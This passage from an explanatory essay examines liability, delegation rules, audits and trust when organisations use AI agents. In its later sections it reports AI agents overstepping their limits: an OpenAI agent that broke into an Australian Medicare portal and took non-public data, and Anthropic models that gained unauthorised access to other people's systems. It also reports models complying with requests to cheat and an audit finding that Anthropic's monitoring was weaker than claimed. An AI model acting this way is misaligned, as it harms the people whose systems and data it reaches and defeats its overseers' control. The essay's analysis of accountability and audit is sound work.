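Companies could abuse the choice between accepting liability and asking the customer for approval, though. Suppose a sub-agent has a one in 1,000 chance of wasting a $2,000 payment. Accepting liability costs the company $2 on average, while asking costs it almost nothing because the customer does the reviewing. The company will therefore ask too often, and a customer who gets twenty requests a day will stop reading them, as many users of coding agents may have done. If she approves a request without reading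 it, she bears any resulting loss. The rule would work better if her approval covered only what the request clearly showed, and if companies had to accept liability for small payments without asking.

### One mistaken payment of $2,000

A customer asks her AI assistant to book a hotel for a weekend in June, which she expects to cost about $600. The assistant passes the task to a booking agent run by another company, but writes "July" instead of "June". July is high season, so the booking agent pays $2,000 for a nonrefundable room. She cannot travel in July, and the hotel cannot resell the room. The booking agent and the hotel did what they were asked.

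If the payment came from her bank account under terms like Citi's, and the assistant's terms exclude liability for mistakes, she loses the full $2,000. The table compares this outcome with those under a card issuer's guarantee, a separate account holding $600, and a firebreak where the assistant hands over the task.

| Arrangement | Customer | Assistant's provider | Card issuer | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
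| Bank terms like Citi's | $2,000 | $0 | – | $0 |
| Issuer guarantee | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Separate account, hotel wants full payment | $0 | $0 | – | $0 |
| Separate account, hotel takes a $600 deposit, no legal limit | $2,000 | $0 | – | $0 |
| The same deposit, with a legal limit like the peculium's | $600 | $0 | – | $1,400 |
| Firebreak, provider accepts liability | $0 | $2,000 | – | $0 |
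| Firebreak, provider asks and she notices the date | $0 | $0 | – | $0 |

With the guarantee, the issuer refunds her and may try to recover the money from the hotel, but it will probably fail because the hotel can show an order for July. The issuer then bears the loss and spreads it over everyone's fees, unless it has a contract with the assistant's provider.

The separate account fully protects her if the hotel demands the whole price, because the payment fails. But it helps only because the mistaken booking was expensive. If the wrong room had been $550, the payment would have gone through and she would have borne the loss. If the hotel accepts $600 as a deposit and the booking binds her, she still owes $1,400. A legal limit would shift that $1,400 loss to the hotel, which is hard on a hotel that made no mistake.

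The firebreak gives the best result if the provider asks a clear question. A message reading "2–4 July, $2,000, no refund" would let most people catch the mistake in a few seconds. If the provider accepts liability instead, its promise has to cover any payment that departs from her request, including one that went wrong because of what the assistant told the next agent. A promise to cover "errors by other agents" would leave her with the loss, because the booking agent made no error.

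Only the assistant's provider could have compared "June" with "July" before the money left, so it should ultimately bear the loss. The user will get her money sooner if the issuer refunds her first and then claims the $2,000 from the provider. To make that claim, the issuer needs her original request and the assistant's message to the booking agent. The contract between issuer and provider should therefore make the provider pay if it cannot or will not produce these records. Otherwise, the provider could avoid paying by losing or withholding them.

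## Setting an organisation's rules for delegation

A contract can settle which company pays for an agent's mistake, but not who inside the company has to notice it. The manager who launched the shop's refund agent in March did not think about the new courier, which had been hired in January by someone with no reason to think about refunds. Internal rules can put such people in touch before harm occurs.

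### A named owner

An organisation first has to decide who owns each system. The owner has to know what the system does, correct or stop it when necessary, and explain its mistakes. Kurtz and Krawiecka write in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems do harm. They also report that the identities firms issue to software, such as service accounts and access tokens, outnumber those of people by more than 80 to 1. A large firm may therefore have to find out which systems it runs before it can name their owners.

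British financial regulation has a strict version of named ownership. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019, a regulator must approve senior managers before they start, and the firm must file a statement of each one's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Managers may delegate, provided they choose an appropriate person and "oversee the discharge of the delegated responsibility effectively".

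This duty also covers a supplier's work. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many of them could not use their accounts, some for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. By the same standard, the shop's manager would be to blame for reading the April report on the courier fault and changing nothing.

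Singapore's guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is less strict about who can be an owner. It recommends tying each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A department is a poor choice of owner, because everyone in it can assume that a colleague is watching. A supervising agent is also a poor choice unless a person answers for it. The government launched the framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

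The rules can also name the wrong owner. If the refunds manager needs the sales director's permission to pause the agent, the director is the real owner, even when the rules name the manager. The shop should either name the director or let the manager pause the agent without asking.

### One owner or nine

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

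AI agents can behave in a similar way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

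In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which could not talk to one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

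An AI model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers only observed the behaviours and did not assign them, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

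Srinivasan and colleagues also tried several ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. When the manager also wrote a safety specification, the gain was 32 points. The programmers who shared responsibility had also been told to fix any safety problem they saw, wherever it came from. This suggests that they failed to act more because they could assume someone else would than because they lacked permission.

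The results were weaker on a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Single agents scored 12 points higher than teams on safety, but adding only a safety lead improved the teams' score by just 1.5 points, which could be chance. Adding both a lead and a specification improved it by 8.5 points. Ordinary teams noticed the misinformation in only about 7% of runs, whereas they noticed the missed sepsis cases in 27%, and putting someone in charge of a problem may not help much if nobody notices it.

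A shop that replaced its refund agent with a team of agents would have good reason to make one of them the safety lead. The lead could fix files, but the shop would still need a human owner, because the lead cannot owe a customer an explanation.

### The scope of authority

The owner then has to decide what the agent may do alone. Transaction value is a poor measure of harm, even though it is an obvious limit to set. For example, wiping a $10 memory card may destroy irreplaceable photographs.

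A limit on each claim also does little to limit the total. The agent decides about 3,300 claims a day, so with a limit of $1,000 per claim it could pay out up to $3.3 million in a day. That could happen if someone found a message that tricked the agent and shared it online. The shop therefore needs a daily limit, set somewhat above what it normally refunds in a day.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, set the scope of an agent that handles its staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets and requests for access, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of these. For another 30%, such as requests to repair a failed connection, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. The agent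 does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for requests for access. The company can withdraw an impostor's access, but it can't take back information the impostor has already read. The person who made the request also confirms that the agent handled it properly, so this check is unlikely to catch an impostor.

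IMDA prefers enforcing limits in software to instructing the agent to follow them. In the shop, the payment system should reject any refund above $1,000, even if the agent requests it. IMDA also advises against letting people give an agent more authority than they have. Otherwise, a clerk who may approve refunds of up to $200 could get a $900 refund through by asking the agent to approve it.

### Running the system and auditing it

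The refunds manager should not audit the refund agent, because the audit may reveal the manager's own mistakes. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping refunds low has even less reason to look for wrong refusals. The auditor should report to someone above the manager, choose which claims to read, and have read-only access to the log. The auditor should not repair the agent either, since the next audit would then partly cover the auditor's own work. A shop too small to employ an auditor could pay its accountant to read 50 refusals a month.

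Independent review achieves little if nobody has to act on it. In the sepsis study, adding reviewers did not reliably make the software safer, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues had more success in a third set of tasks, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. They added an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of delegation but had authority over the whole team. With Claude Opus 4.1, these teams' proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. The shop's auditor doesn't need that much authority, but the manager should have to answer each finding by a deadline.

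### When a person has to approve

IMDA recommends human approval for acts that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. If the approver cannot be reached, the agent should not act. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, but still show the facts the decision depends on, such as the delivery date.

To check whether approvers are reviewing the agent's decisions, IMDA suggests tracking how quickly they respond and how often they overrule the agent, since a low overrule rate may mean that they approve everything. But it may also mean that the agent is usually right. Among the shop's flagged claims, 1.2% are wrong, so a clerk who catches 80% of errors would overrule the agent about once in 100 claims. That clerk would have less than a 1% chance of reviewing 500 flagged claims without overruling the agent, so a clerk who did so has probably stopped checking. If the 500 claims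 were chosen at random, the same clerk would have about a 45% chance of finding nothing to correct, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that the clerk had stopped checking.

### Who hears about changes and faults

The owner needs some information before anything goes wrong. The shop should require anyone who changes the courier, the returns policy or the model to tell the refunds manager, who then repeats the agent's tests. If that rule had been in place in January, the manager would have known to include five-day deliveries in the test claims.

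Whoever finds a fault should tell the manager and the auditor the same day. A clerk should not need the manager's permission to contact the auditor, because the manager may have caused the fault. The provider also needs to hear about the fault if other shops could have the same problem. The shop should contact customers who lost money, even if they never complained.

### A delegation table for the refund system

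The shop can fit most of these decisions on one page. The page should start with the names of the owner (here, the refunds manager), a deputy who has the same powers when the owner is away, and the auditor.

| Act | What the agent may do | What a person must do | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a refund of up to $1,000 | Approve it, within the daily limit | Nothing | Auditor reads a random sample |
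| Refuse a claim of up to $1,000 | Refuse it, unless software has flagged the claim | A clerk decides flagged claims before the customer hears | Auditor reads a random sample and plants known errors |
| Decide a claim above $1,000 | Recommend a decision | A senior clerk decides | Auditor rereads one in ten |
| Wipe or resell returned goods | Nothing for 30 days, then propose it | The warehouse supervisor approves each item | Auditor compares approvals with warehouse records |
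| Change the agent's instructions, limits or model | Nothing | The manager approves the change after new tests | Auditor receives the test results |
| Pause or restart the agent | Stop and ask when data are missing | Any clerk may pause it; only the manager may restart it | Auditor reviews every restart |
| Respond to a repeated error | Report it | The finder tells the manager and auditor that day; the manager corrects it or pauses the agent | Auditor confirms the correction within five working days |

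Any clerk can pause the agent because a mistaken pause causes the shop only some delay, whereas a mistaken restart could lead to more wrong refusals.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers work under a simpler rule, because one of their most important checks is very quick. An AI tool that drafts a legal argument may cite a case that does not exist. Looking up a case to confirm that it exists takes a minute or two, so a lawyer can check all 20 citations in a brief in well under an hour.

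The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing professional duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tool's limits and check its output as thoroughly as the task requires. Before filing anything in court, they must review it, including the citations, and correct any errors. Senior lawyers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that their staff follow them. The opinion is advisory, but under a federal court rule, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry.

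Courts therefore treat the failure to check as the lawyer's own fault. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and accepted its answer that the case was. The judge imposed a single $5,000 fine on him, the colleague who had signed the filing, and their firm. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own work was no substitute for looking up the case.

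The problem has grown quickly since then. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. These figures include decisions that imposed no sanction, such as those where the court only issued a warning, and many of the people involved were representing themselves.

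The penalties can be substantial:

- An Ontario lawyer has to pay the province's law society C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in Canada, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).
- A New York lawyer must pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, after the judge had already ended the case because of them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
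- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Checking a legal citation involves confirming that the case exists and that the filing represents it accurately. Charlotin's entry for a British immigration case from November 2025 records one invented case and four real ones that the lawyer had misrepresented. Finding misrepresentations means reading the cases, which takes much longer than confirming that they exist. One US state's new court rules require filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

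The shop need not check every refund just because lawyers must check every citation. Spending an hour to keep invented cases out of court is worthwhile, whereas reading every refund claim costs more than it saves. Even the bar association doesn't require lawyers to check everything. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all, if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate.

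### Code that an AI wrote

Some open-source software projects also make the person who submits AI-written work answer for it. Contributors to the Linux operating system kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The project's guidance forbids AI agents from adding this line and requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate line names the AI tool. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, also expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their work during review.

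These rules require the person who chose to use AI to do the first round of checking. Otherwise, a contributor could generate thousands of lines in a few minutes and leave volunteers to spend days reading them.

The submitter's check is harder than the lawyer's, because nobody can look up whether new code is correct. A careful programmer may read every line and still miss a fault. So it is reasonable to expect submitters to explain and help repair their code, but not to blame them for every fault. They also rarely have to pay for damage their code causes. The Linux licence disclaims any warranty, so a company whose server crashes will usually have no claim against the person who submitted the code.

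### What internal rules change about liability

The shop's delegation table does not bind its customers. The shop still owes them their refunds, and naming an owner in the table doesn't transfer that debt to them. Even under the Senior Managers Regime, Abarca's fine was in addition to TSB's.

The table matters more when a claimant has to prove carelessness. Following a sensible rule is evidence that the shop took reasonable care, and ignoring its own rule is evidence against it. Neither is conclusive, because a court can find that the rule was too lax or stricter than the law requires. Some firms may therefore write vague rules that nobody can accuse them of breaking. A short list of specific rules that staff can follow is safer, particularly where the law lowers penalties for firms that monitor properly.

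Rules can also create a check that exists only on paper. Suppose the table makes one clerk responsible for all flagged claims, and the shop later changes its software so that it flags 60,000 claims a month instead of 10,000. Working 160 hours a month, the clerk now has less than ten seconds per claim. Approval becomes a formality, and the clerk becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for whoever set the workload. The table should make the manager responsible for staffing as well as for the agent.

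US court rules give some protection against firms that shift blame onto junior staff. The federal rule on signing court filings normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its lawyers and employees. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline, and lawyers at a second firm put its contents into a brief without knowing where the citations came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. The court official handling the dispute ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and did not penalise any individual lawyer.

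Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. That may have spared him the fine, but the judge still found that he had broken the rules. Refusing to file the brief until he had checked it would have been better for everyone. A refund clerk who receives 400 flagged refusals just before closing time should also have the right to leave them until morning, and the agent should not be able to send them in the meantime.

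## How delegation and checking affect trust

Even if the shop follows its own rules, its customers cannot see that it does. When the agent refuses a claim and the shop says it checks such decisions carefully, the customer has to decide whether to believe it. Outsiders usually have no power to audit, so they need some other reason to accept the principal's word.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill. For Baier, trusting someone means letting them have the power to harm you, in the belief that their goodwill will keep them from using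 it.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan objects to the view of the European Commission's expert group on AI that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. He thinks calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the firms. On this view, a shop relies on its AI refund agent but does not trust it. A customer may trust the shop, or she may only be relying on it to treat her fairly because it fears bad reviews.

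An audit replaces trust in whatever somebody has checked, and gives people a reason to trust the principal with the rest. Customers wouldn't need to trust the shop about refunds if it could prove to all of them that every decision was right, but an audit rarely proves that much. If the shop reads a random 1,500 of its 100,000 monthly claims, 98,500 go unread, and a customer who hears that the sample was clean still has to trust the shop to have drawn it fairly and reported it honestly. If someone else does the checking, customers also have to trust the auditor.

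An audit can also destroy trust that people should never have had. Baier proposed that trust is sound only if it would survive each side learning what the other is relying on. Suppose customers accept refusals because they assume a person has read each one, and the shop relies on them not finding out that nobody has. An auditor who reveals this will leave the customers better off, even though they will trust the shop less.

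### When audit rewards the wrong thing

The philosopher Onora O'Neill and the accounting scholar Michael Power worried that audits can damage well-founded trust. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors cannot easily judge whether a lesson was good, so they tend to examine the organisation's system for checking its lessons instead. Power thought organisations respond in one of two ways. Some produce the paperwork and carry on as before, so outsiders learn little about the work from the audit. Others reorganise the work around what an auditor can measure, which makes the work worse.

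In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill argued that officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and that professionals then work to meet the indicators instead of serving their patients or pupils. She compared constant inspection to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. She also doubted that making everything public would help, because people who know that anyone may read their words have a reason to write evasively.

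The shop could easily make this mistake by judging its clerks on how many flagged claims had the "reason" box filled in. The clerks would soon fill in every box, probably with "outside policy".

People need evidence to decide whether to trust strangers. A patient who has seen the same doctor for 20 years may not need a league table, but someone who buys one camera from a website has no history with the people who run it. O'Neill largely agrees. She wanted people to place their trust well, which takes evidence they can understand and question, and she recommended fewer targets and more independent judgment by people who know the work. By that standard, it would be better to tell customers what share of planted errors the clerks caught than how many boxes they filled in.

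Both arguments were about human professionals, who can lose heart when nobody trusts them. A refund agent cannot be demoralised, so the shop can inspect it as often as it likes. The worry about indicators still applies, because an agent set to do well on a measure may do so without serving the measure's purpose. An agent can also write a tidy explanation for every refusal with almost no effort, so these explanations are even weaker evidence of careful work than they were when a clerk had to write them.

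### What control does to a human delegate

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the harm distrust can do. They paired students as principal and delegate and gave each delegate 120 points. The principal first chose whether to set a minimum the delegate had to give or leave the delegate free to give any amount. The delegate then decided how many points to give, and the principal received double that number.

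When the principal set a minimum of 10, delegates gave 17.5 points on average, compared with 23.0 when the principal set none. The principal therefore received 35 points instead of 46. A minimum of 5 reduced the average more, from 25.1 to 12.2. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because it forced the least generous delegates to give more. Many delegates who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Delegates did not react this way when the experimenters imposed the minimum.

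Later work suggests the damage is usually smaller. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two lower minimums and 476 people. They mostly found the same effect, but it was usually too small to make control counterproductive.

These results concern only human delegates and are most relevant to the shop's clerks. A minimum contribution also differs from an audit because it limits what a delegate may do without revealing what the delegate did. A clerk may be more offended if a manager singles them out for checks than if a rule plants test errors among everyone's claims.

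### What delegation does to the principal

Delegating can also protect a principal from blame. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), using groups of four. One person could give everyone 5 points, give himself and a second person 9 each and the other two 1 each, or let the second person choose between these splits. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

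Recipients who ended up with 1 point mainly punished whoever had made the choice. A principal who delegated and got 9 points from the delegate's unfair choice avoided most of the punishment he would have received for making that choice himself. Principals also delegated more often when recipients could punish them, which suggests they did so partly to avoid blame. The delegates in this experiment, too, were all human.

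Nils Köbis and colleagues tested delegation to machines in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants saw a die roll, and the higher the number reported, the more they earned. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a program that reported it for them. About half were honest when they chose the data the program learned from, and fewer than one in six were honest when they only set the program's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

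The participants knew what maximising profit would mean, but they did not have to tell the program to lie. Similarly, a shop manager who gives a refund agent the goal of "keeping costs down" may never have to write "refuse valid claims". The shop should therefore record the agent's goals as well as its instructions.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI model. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But most people who were told to cheat as much as possible refused, whereas the models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so these compliance rates may not apply to current ones. The results about goals depend on how people behave, which is less likely to have changed.

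### Whom people blame when a machine does harm

Bartling and Fischbacher's principals could shift blame onto a person who had made a choice. Kneer and Christen found that a machine can also attract blame, although it seems a less convincing culprit. They asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany to read about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory. The pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human in half the versions and an AI in the other half, and readers rated each party's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

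In all three countries, readers held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, though the AI's average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the US and Germany and close to the middle in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI than when he had sent a human. The combined rating for general and pilot hardly differed between the two versions, so readers may have shifted some of the responsibility from the AI to the general.

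A principal should therefore expect more blame for a machine's act than for a human delegate's, but less than for their own. However, the survey measured responsibility, not punishment. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in which superiors avoided more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. People may therefore hold a principal more responsible for a machine's act than for a human delegate's, yet punish the principal less. The survey's scenario also involved a war crime, so its results may not be a good guide to how customers react to a refused refund.

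People also judge differently when they are the principal. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reported a survey in which one in seven Britons feared that an AI agent could get them into legal trouble. Many respondents would blame the agent's designer rather than accept responsibility themselves.

### When only the principal has the record

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been given the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

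| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

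OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. That helps explain the first 54 days of delay, but less so the next 29, after which the company emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The government was slow too. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

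The email said that OpenAI had found "no evidence" that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, and offered to supply supporting evidence. Services Australia could test part of this account by examining its own portal for the flaw and by comparing the account with whatever its server logs had recorded. Ordinary Australians could do neither, and a tamper-evident record would not have helped them, because only OpenAI had the record and nobody outside knew there was anything to ask about.

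Outsiders can sometimes learn from a principal's silence. Suppose three shops wrongly deny 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6% of claims, and customers, who cannot tell them apart, assume the average of 0.3%. The best shop gains by publishing its audited rate. Customers now assume an average of 0.4% for the other two, so the second shop gains by publishing as well. Customers can then infer from the third shop's silence that it is the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out versions of this argument in 1981.

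Customers can draw a conclusion from a shop's silence only if they know that the shop has a record, can believe what it publishes, and can rule out innocent reasons for keeping quiet. Australia did not know in July that OpenAI had anything to disclose, so it could not conclude anything from OpenAI's silence.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered to Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Albanese, who had at first criticised the company's response, said the company had been constructive and open since the disclosure. But the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its own agencies, so it did not treat the company's explanation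 as enough.

### What an independent auditor adds

A principal may have a good reason to keep its record private. The shop's log contains customers' letters, and an AI company's files contain research that rivals would like to see. An independent auditor can read such a record and report on it without publishing it.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone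 could not have discovered this.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions. This veto power makes favourable reviews less convincing, because readers never see the reviews a company has blocked. It matters less here because the review was critical and Anthropic still allowed METR to publish it.

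METR got more access from 15 October, when six of its staff could begin using Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). It could still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers. But METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers knew roughly how much they were taking on trust.

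*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Friendship and the fear of losing access would both tend to make an auditor lenient. That is a good reason to give METR's criticisms of Anthropic more weight than its reassurances, but not a good reason to prefer having no auditor.

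Preparing for an audit can also reveal what a company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR then found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

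### When a promise is enough

The customer with the $500 camera can reasonably accept "we will answer for it" without seeing the shop's log. She knows when the parcel arrived and has the courier's receipt, so she can tell whether the shop kept its promise. If it did not, she loses $500 and can warn others. She may also have bought from the shop before and found it fair.

A customer who has thrown away the receipt and half believes the shop's refusal may never learn that the shop owes her anything, so she needs somebody outside the shop to check. A public agency that does not know its portal has been breached also needs an outside check, as do people who would suffer from a catastrophe that nobody could compensate them for.

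How independent an auditor should be depends on what the principal could gain by hiding a fault. For the shop, it may be enough that its accountant picks 50 refusals a month from the complete log and publishes the number of errors, even if the manager objects. An AI company whose next product depends on the result should not be able to choose the auditor, select the evidence or end the audit. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR wide access, but Anthropic can withdraw that access, and only a law or a binding contract could change that.

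An audit can also make a shop's promise to pay more believable, because an accountant's monthly count makes the shop's errors harder to hide. If a shop can read its own log but won't let anyone else see even a sample, customers have little reason to be reassured by its ability to check.
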